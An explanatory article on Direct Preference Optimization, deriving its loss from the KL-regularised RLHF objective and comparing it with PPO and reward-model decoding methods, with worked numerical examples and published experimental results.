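# Direct Preference Optimization and the Reuse of DPO-Tuned Models as Baselines for Decoding

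## What must a reader know about preference training and decoding?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and the first ChatGPT. RLHF trains a separate network to score answers and then runs reinforcement learning against those scores. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model to the judgements with a single classification loss. Developers have published many models tuned this way, and newer methods steer such models as they generate text, without changing their weights.

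### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule: multiply together the probability of each token given everything before it. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the model,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

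The product of several hundred token probabilities, each below one, is tiny, so in practice software adds their logarithms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the equivalent form, in which the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for a two-word verdict on a film that had a lukewarm but favourable review, and the model has only two possible first tokens, each with two possible continuations.

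| Answer | P(first token) | P(second token, given the first) | P(answer) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not good | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Not bad | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Fairly good | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Fairly dull | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 |

"Not bad" has probability 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. The last column lists invented quality scores like those RLHF trains a network to assign.

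### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A model pretrained on web text learns to continue text, not necessarily to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about other capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of RLHF, trains the model to answer by showing it prompts with good answers and raising the probability of the answers' tokens. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually excludes the prompt's tokens. According to Lambert, this stage uses about 10,000 examples in the standard recipe that developed around InstructGPT.

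The SFT model can answer questions, but it has learned only by imitation. Each example pushes it toward one particular answer, and nothing in the loss marks any answer as bad. Writing a good demonstration is also much harder than telling which of two answers is better, for both people and AI judges, so the next stage collects comparisons. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks one as preferred, which produces a preference pair.

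### A reward model from comparisons

A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden number, its reward r, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r(x, y_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer has reward 2 and the other reward 1, labellers should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the preference rate depends only on the difference between the rewards. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

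The reward model is the network that learns these numbers. Developers often start it from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs one score for a prompt and answer. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the dispreferred one. If the two answers have rewards 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when the labeller chose the other, so a wrongly ordered pair changes the scores more. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

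The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient simplification. It gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Lambert notes that measured preferences may well not be transitive. That score also has to combine everything people care about in an answer. The reward model is therefore a proxy for human preference, fitted on a limited range of text, and optimising against it can produce answers that score highly but that people do not prefer.

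### Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty

The last stage trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues state the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

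Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the log-ratio log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the tuned model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, and the better answer has a reward of 1 and the worse a reward of 0. The table shows the objective's value as training shifts probability to the better answer.

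| P(better answer) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The best probability is nearly 1 when β = 0.1 but about 0.73 when β = 1. With β = 1, a probability of 1 scores worse than no training.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty even though it gives up some reward. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so its scores mean little once the policy's output moves far from that text. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

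The classic algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Because generated text is discrete, gradients cannot flow from the reward back through the sampled words, so PPO learns by trial and error. In each round, the policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training) generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty. A value network estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO raises a token's probability if the outcome is better than that estimate and lowers it if the outcome is worse. It also limits each change by clipping. With a clipping width of 0.2, for example, a token that did better than expected stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the policy sampled it.

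This stage takes a lot of computation and tuning. It uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value network) and updates two of them. The current policy must generate fresh answers, token by token, throughout training, because a fixed dataset would soon stop reflecting the policy as it changes. Practitioners must also choose β, the clipping width, the learning rates, the sampling temperature and the number of gradient steps per batch. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed DPO as a replacement, call the procedure complex and often unstable. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning is worth the trouble, but agrees that it needs far more infrastructure than DPO-like methods. DPO keeps the objective above and replaces both this stage and the reward model with one loss on preference pairs.

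Developers no longer use the three stages as a complete recipe. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines in which developers train several specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then distil them into one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a successor to PPO that is popular for training reasoning, removes the value network by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Many reasoning set-ups also switch off the KL penalty. The KL-regularised objective still matters here because DPO solves it.

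### Turning probabilities into text

Training settles the probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that turns them into text, and one model can produce quite different answers under different procedures.

Greedy decoding appends the most probable token at each step. In the film example, it picks "Not" and then "good", which gives an answer with probability 0.33, even though "Fairly good" has probability 0.36. Choosing the most probable token at each step may therefore not produce the most probable answer. It may not produce the answer with the highest reward either, since "Not good" has a reward of only 2. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so over many runs the four answers appear with the frequencies shown in the table, and the average reward is 4.12.

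Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the language model. It samples N complete answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In the film example, the expected reward rises from 4.12 with one sample to 5.05 with two and 5.66 with four. The model must generate N full answers for every one the user sees, and the gains shrink as N grows. Best-of-N can also only return something that the model was already fairly likely to write. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

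### The value of an unfinished answer

Best-of-N scores answers only after they are complete. Steering decoding token by token is harder because each token must be chosen while the answer is unfinished, and an ordinary reward model scores whole answers. This kind of steering requires the Q-function, which is the expected final reward if a given token comes next and a given policy generates the rest.

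In the film example the sums are short. If the model itself writes the second token by sampling,

- Q("Not") = 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 6 = 3.8
- Q("Fairly") = 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 4.6

So "Fairly" is the better first token, although the model gives "Not" the higher probability. If a different policy finishes the answer, one that always takes the continuation with the higher reward, Q("Not") becomes 6 and Q("Fairly") becomes 5, so "Not" is now the better first token. A token's value therefore depends on the policy that writes the rest of the answer, and the symbol Q* usually denotes the value under the best possible policy. Much of the argument over decoding from a DPO-tuned model is about which policy to use when defining Q.

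With a real vocabulary and answers of several hundred tokens, there are too many continuations to add up. An alternative is to sample some completions of the partial answer, called rollouts, and average their rewards, but this average is noisy. If the model generates a single rollout for each first token in the film example, "Not" comes out ahead 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance. More rollouts reduce the noise, but each one requires generating another completion, and the method may need a batch of them for every candidate token at every step.

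### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on decoding use the word "baseline" for two different things. A baseline model is a working component: an already aligned model, often a DPO-tuned one, that a new procedure calls on while it runs. A comparison baseline is what the new procedure has to beat, and best-of-N often serves as one. (In reinforcement learning the word has yet another use, for a number that algorithms subtract from the reward to make training less noisy. PPO's value network supplies such a number.)

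A single experiment can use a DPO-tuned model both as part of a decoding method and as the baseline for that method. Suppose the method uses the model to optimize for a new reward, and scores higher on that reward than the model does under plain sampling. This comparison fairly measures what the decoding adds, but the baseline is easy to beat because the DPO-tuned model was never trained on the new reward. The comparison also doesn't show whether best-of-N with the same reward model, or another round of training, would have done as well.

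## How does DPO replace the reward model and reinforcement learning with one loss?

PPO searches by trial and error for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. That policy also has an exact formula, which researchers knew before DPO but could not compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted that expression into the ordinary reward-model loss. The term that could not be computed cancels, leaving a loss that trains the language model directly.

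### The best policy in closed form

Fix one prompt x. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers, so the whole objective is a single average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right].$$

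The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers. It is never negative, but it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

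Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so training can change only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z(x).

The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1.

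| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.405 |

The products sum to 1.344, which is Z(x). The optimal policy still makes A more likely than B, even though A has the lower reward. Always giving answer B would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, for a score of −0.61, compared with 0.20 for the reference model and 0.295 for the optimal policy. B becomes more likely than A only when β falls below about 0.72. At β = 0.1, B has nearly all the probability.

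### Solving for the reward

The formula can't be used as it stands because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers that are exactly 100 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

They instead take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

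The first term is β times the log-ratio, which is the implicit reward. The second still contains Z(x), but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on reward differences, and in a difference the second term cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right).$$

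In the example, the implicit rewards are log(0.595/0.8) = −0.295 for A and log(0.405/0.2) = 0.705 for B. Both are 0.295 below the true rewards, so their difference is still 1 and the predicted probability that B is preferred is still 73%.

Nobody knows π*, but the equation links it to something that developers can observe, which is how often labellers prefer one answer to another. DPO puts the trainable model π_θ in its place and fits it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood:

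$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. Minimising it fits a reward to the comparisons, and the model itself is the optimal policy for that reward, so no reinforcement learning is needed. The same cancellation works when labellers rank several answers, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss for this case from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings.

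### The loss on one preference pair

Suppose that after some training, with β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of two answers have changed as follows.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −45 | −42 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Dispreferred | −48 | −50 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller chooses the preferred answer is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693.

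The loss depends on how the two answers' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, not on which answer is now more likely. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define a matching measure of success called contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer has gained probability relative to the other one, with half credit for no change. In the 0.8/0.2 example, the odds of A against B fall from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, which counts as a success although the model still gives A, the worse answer, more often. The preferred answer can also lose probability, as it often does in practice, and still count as a success if the other answer's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, log-probabilities of −46 and −54 would give the same margin of 0.5.

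In the loss, β limits how far the model moves from the reference model, without a separate KL term. Each log-ratio is multiplied by β to give a reward. To match a 73% preference, the two responses' rewards must differ by 1, so their log-ratios must differ by 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1 and 2 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the same preferences while moving less. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

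### What the gradient does

For a single pair, write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big].$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update. Training steps against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and the second lowers that of the dispreferred one. The reference model is frozen, so it doesn't affect this direction, but it does affect the size of the step.

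The sigmoid in front of the bracket weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong ordering. In the example above, the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, it would be 0.622. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which drops to 0.05 when the margin reaches 3, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little further effect. β also multiplies the whole expression.

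The weight matters because the log-probability of a bad answer can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried training that simply raises one log-probability and lowers the other, and on summarisation it produced long runs of a single repeated word. (The appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would put the emphasis on pairs that the model already gets right. The main text has it correctly.)

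### Why dropping Z(x) loses nothing that matters

The implicit reward differs from the true reward by β log Z(x), so DPO cannot recover the true reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the 0.8/0.2 example, the true rewards of 0 and 1 are equivalent to the implicit rewards of −0.295 and 0.705. The preferences match because they depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding a constant to every answer's reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies all the products in the closed form by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

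Theorem 1 of the paper shows that for every reward function, there is a language model whose implicit reward is equivalent to it. The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The paper also shows that in each group of equivalent rewards, exactly one is an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) is 1. In the example this is the pair −0.295 and 0.705, since 0.8e^(−0.295) + 0.2e^(0.705) = 1. Training a language model in place of a reward model therefore does not, in principle, restrict which preferences it can learn. But implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own β log Z(x).

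The missing term, β log Z(x), also helps explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting it from the reward does not change the best policy, but without the subtraction the gradient estimates can be very noisy. RLHF systems either train a value network to estimate the term or roughly approximate it with the reward of a human-written answer. DPO needs neither because its implicit reward already includes the subtraction.

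### The training loop

Ideally, the preference pairs consist of the reference model's own answers. Developers usually reuse a public preference dataset instead, and take as the reference model the SFT model that wrote its answers. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers, which brings it closer to the text in the dataset. The rest is ordinary supervised training:

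```
policy    = trainable copy of the SFT model
reference = frozen copy of the SFT model

for each batch of (prompt, preferred, dispreferred):
    # log-probability of a whole answer = sum over its tokens
    ratio_w = logprob(policy, preferred)    - logprob(reference, preferred)
    ratio_l = logprob(policy, dispreferred) - logprob(reference, dispreferred)
    loss    = mean(-log_sigmoid(beta * (ratio_w - ratio_l)))
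    update policy to reduce loss
```

Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't generate text during training. The answers already exist, so each model can compute the probabilities of all their tokens in one parallel pass.

DPO keeps two language models in memory, the policy and the reference model, and only the policy needs gradients and optimiser state. If every network had seven billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone would take up 56 GB for PPO's four networks and 28 GB for DPO's two. Because the reference model and the dataset never change, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several reinforcement-learning methods that have no value network. The memory gap between these methods and DPO is smaller, but like PPO they must generate answers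 during training.

### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only under several conditions.

- Labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise no reward function reproduces their preferences, and there is no true reward to recover.
- The language model can represent π*. The derivation lets π be any distribution over answers. Theorem 1 guarantees that some distribution expresses each reward, not that some setting of a particular network's weights does.
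- The preference pairs cover the answers that the policy might give. If the data compare only answers A and B, the loss is the same whether a third answer has probability 0.01 or 0.9. In RLHF, the KL penalty would count such a jump.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss. RLHF needs this too, for both the reward model and the policy.

More data helps with coverage, and better optimisation helps training get closer to the minimum. Neither fixes a wrong preference model or a network that cannot represent the optimum, and recent theory has focused on these two problems.

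### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

The Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each result means a reward difference of 1, so A's reward must be 2 higher than C's, and A should win 88% of their comparisons. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results, even though all three are consistent with ranking A above B above C. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict win rates of 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

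Wills and colleagues turn this mismatch into a general measure. They convert each preference rate into log-odds, which are the reward differences in a Bradley-Terry model, and add them around a triangle of answers, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum must be zero if rewards exist, but in the example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average squared sum over random triples, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove an upper bound on DPO's excess loss with two terms. One shrinks as the network grows, while the other is proportional to the triangle-curl and does not shrink. Under additional boundedness assumptions, they also prove a lower bound, so a larger network can't remove the error when the triangle-curl is above zero.

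This is a limit on scoring answers with single numbers, so it applies equally to the reward model in RLHF. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) goes further and concludes that DPO and RLHF may end at very different policies. It drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and works out which policy minimises the DPO loss. That policy shifts probability toward answers that are more common among the preferred answers than among the dispreferred ones, so the implicit reward depends on how the dataset's answers are distributed. But a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on the same pairs would minimise the same function of reward differences, so its rewards would depend on that distribution in the same way. The two methods would diverge only if something else differed, such as the data behind the reward model or what each network can represent.

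### Models that cannot represent the optimum

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so it cannot represent every distribution over those answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the distribution a base model gives when restricted to answers that pass an automatic check. For some base models and some simple checks, no standard model that writes one token at a time can match this distribution, and the best policy such a model can learn may differ greatly from it. The problem affects reinforcement learning as well as DPO.

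*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) explains why the optimal policy is usually harder to represent than the reward. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy has to choose its first token according to everything that might follow. In the film example from the previous section, with β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of "Not" from 0.60 to 0.68 because the high reward for "Not bad" outweighs the poor reward for "Not good". The policy's weights must encode this before the second token is generated.

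When the model cannot represent π*, RLHF aims for the policy with the highest objective value among those the model can represent, while DPO aims for the one whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. ("Misspecified" means that the model family does not contain the truth.) DPO finds the true reward if it is in that set; otherwise, the result depends on which answers the dataset happens to compare.

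The example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single weight θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. The reference model has θ = 0 and assigns each answer a probability of 1/3. The example assumes that there is unlimited data, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss.

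Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A's reward is 1 higher, so DPO sets βθ to about 1 to match. This fits the common comparison well, but it pushes down B, the best answer. Gopalan and colleagues prove the failure for large β. With β = 1, the example has these solutions:

| Training | θ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
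| DPO, nearly all pairs A against C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against B | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When most of the pairs compare A with C, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training and reverses the order of the two best answers. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the expected reward this way, because it can always keep the reference model, and a different model scores better on the RLHF objective only if its gain in expected reward exceeds its KL penalty.

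In this example, DPO moves in the wrong direction only if A-against-C pairs outnumber each of the other kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. The model is also an extreme case because it has only one weight. The example proves that clean, plentiful data and perfect optimisation don't guarantee an improvement, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in a network with billions of weights.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds one adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to patterns that would make no difference to the RLHF solution, at least for small changes to the model. In the example, the numbers can account for A and B both being better than C, which the single weight can't do. The weight can then fit the difference between A and B, and it moves in the right direction whatever the mix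 of pairs.

They tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the general-purpose preference dataset UltraFeedback. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap. These large gains don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores. A free number for every answer might also compensate for mislabelled pairs, for instance, which could help even if the network could represent the optimum.

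### Where a separate reward model helps

RLHF also has a weakness, because its reward model may not be able to represent the true reward. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each method by its policy's value on the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

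| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF finds the best reachable policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

In the bottom-right case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards. An online version of DPO, which keeps collecting labels on new answers from the model being trained, can then outperform both. But Shi and colleagues give an example where only the policy is too limited and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

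An experiment tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using a dataset of safety preferences and a pretrained harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The policy was limited by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was limited and lost to it when the reward model was limited. Because the models are small and the limits artificial, the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it would be in a modern system.

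A separate reward model can also need less data than DPO, even when both networks could represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers where the reward depends on only k of d features. The reward model's error scales as k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs, while DPO's scales as d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constant factors, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many pairs. DPO loses this advantage because its first-token probabilities must combine the reward with the value of what comes next, which can depend on all the features. The theoretical gap relies on a fitting method that looks for rewards with few relevant features, but the same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-2-large in the usual way on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. As the data shrank, the explicit reward model predicted preferences better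 than DPO's implicit reward, for both helpfulness and safety labels.

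## Does DPO train models as well as reinforcement learning does?

DPO matched or beat PPO in the experiments that introduced it in 2023. In later comparisons, with models of up to 34 billion parameters, PPO usually performed better, by a small margin in chat and a large one in competitive programming. The gap is hard to explain because PPO's reward model can be trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, in which case PPO uses no more human judgements than DPO does.

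### The 2023 experiments

The most tightly controlled test by Rafailov and colleagues used film reviews. GPT-2-large was given the opening of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the preference pairs, so the researchers could measure both reward and KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs of several methods, they varied how strongly each method kept the model close to the reference model, using four target divergences for PPO and four values of β for DPO. They recorded the average reward and the divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

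DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores, which were the true reward, instead of a learned reward model. PPO directly optimises the trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model, so with perfect training this version would have at least tied with DPO. The PPO runs therefore fell short of what PPO can do in principle.

The researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model and the largest in the paper, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither method had used for training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference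 summaries and PPO 26%.

People also compared the two models' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time, a modest margin. With 272 responses, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 64% if the responses were independent, and people agreed with each other only 65% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concise summaries and 47% when it didn't, so the winner depended on the prompt's wording.

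In the dialogue experiment, the researchers couldn't get a public PPO model to outperform an untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better.

### Comparisons with stronger PPO

Poorly chosen settings can make PPO look much weaker than it is. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on introductory programming problems. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the problems. Training it with PPO in batches of 64 lowered the solve rate to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (how far each outcome was above or below the value network's estimate) brought the rate back to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

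Tuning PPO mattered less in chat. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses and scored the results with a separate reward model. PPO scored 0.706 before tuning and 0.718 after, while DPO scored 0.611. GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on a wider range of skills. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tune of Llama 2, with each method on the same five datasets of labelled preference pairs, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall average with all five datasets, but its lead was small.

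| Skill | Average lead of PPO over DPO (points) | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Overall | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

Coding is the only skill in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. PPO's lead in safety comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so. Without that dataset, PPO scores slightly lower than DPO on safety. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

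PPO can also use prompts that have no preference labels, because the reward model can score any answer. Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on the benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. For general training, though, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with the larger one raised the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. With Llama 3 8B as the starting point, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead in this experiment, but the results table has PPO ahead.)

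*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) also reports a small gap. A product-search model trained with GRPO scored 0.0021 higher than one trained with a mix of DPO and supervised learning, which is close to the paper's threshold for a practically meaningful difference. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models did not use the same decoding and serving settings and the comparison has not yet been repeated with different random seeds.

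### Fixed pairs and a changing model

One proposed cause of the gap is the coverage problem from the previous section. DPO's preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes, and the loss ignores any shift toward answers outside them. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the data compare only the first two, with the first always winning. Both of these policies fit the data perfectly:

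| P(first) | P(second) | P(third) | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.89 |

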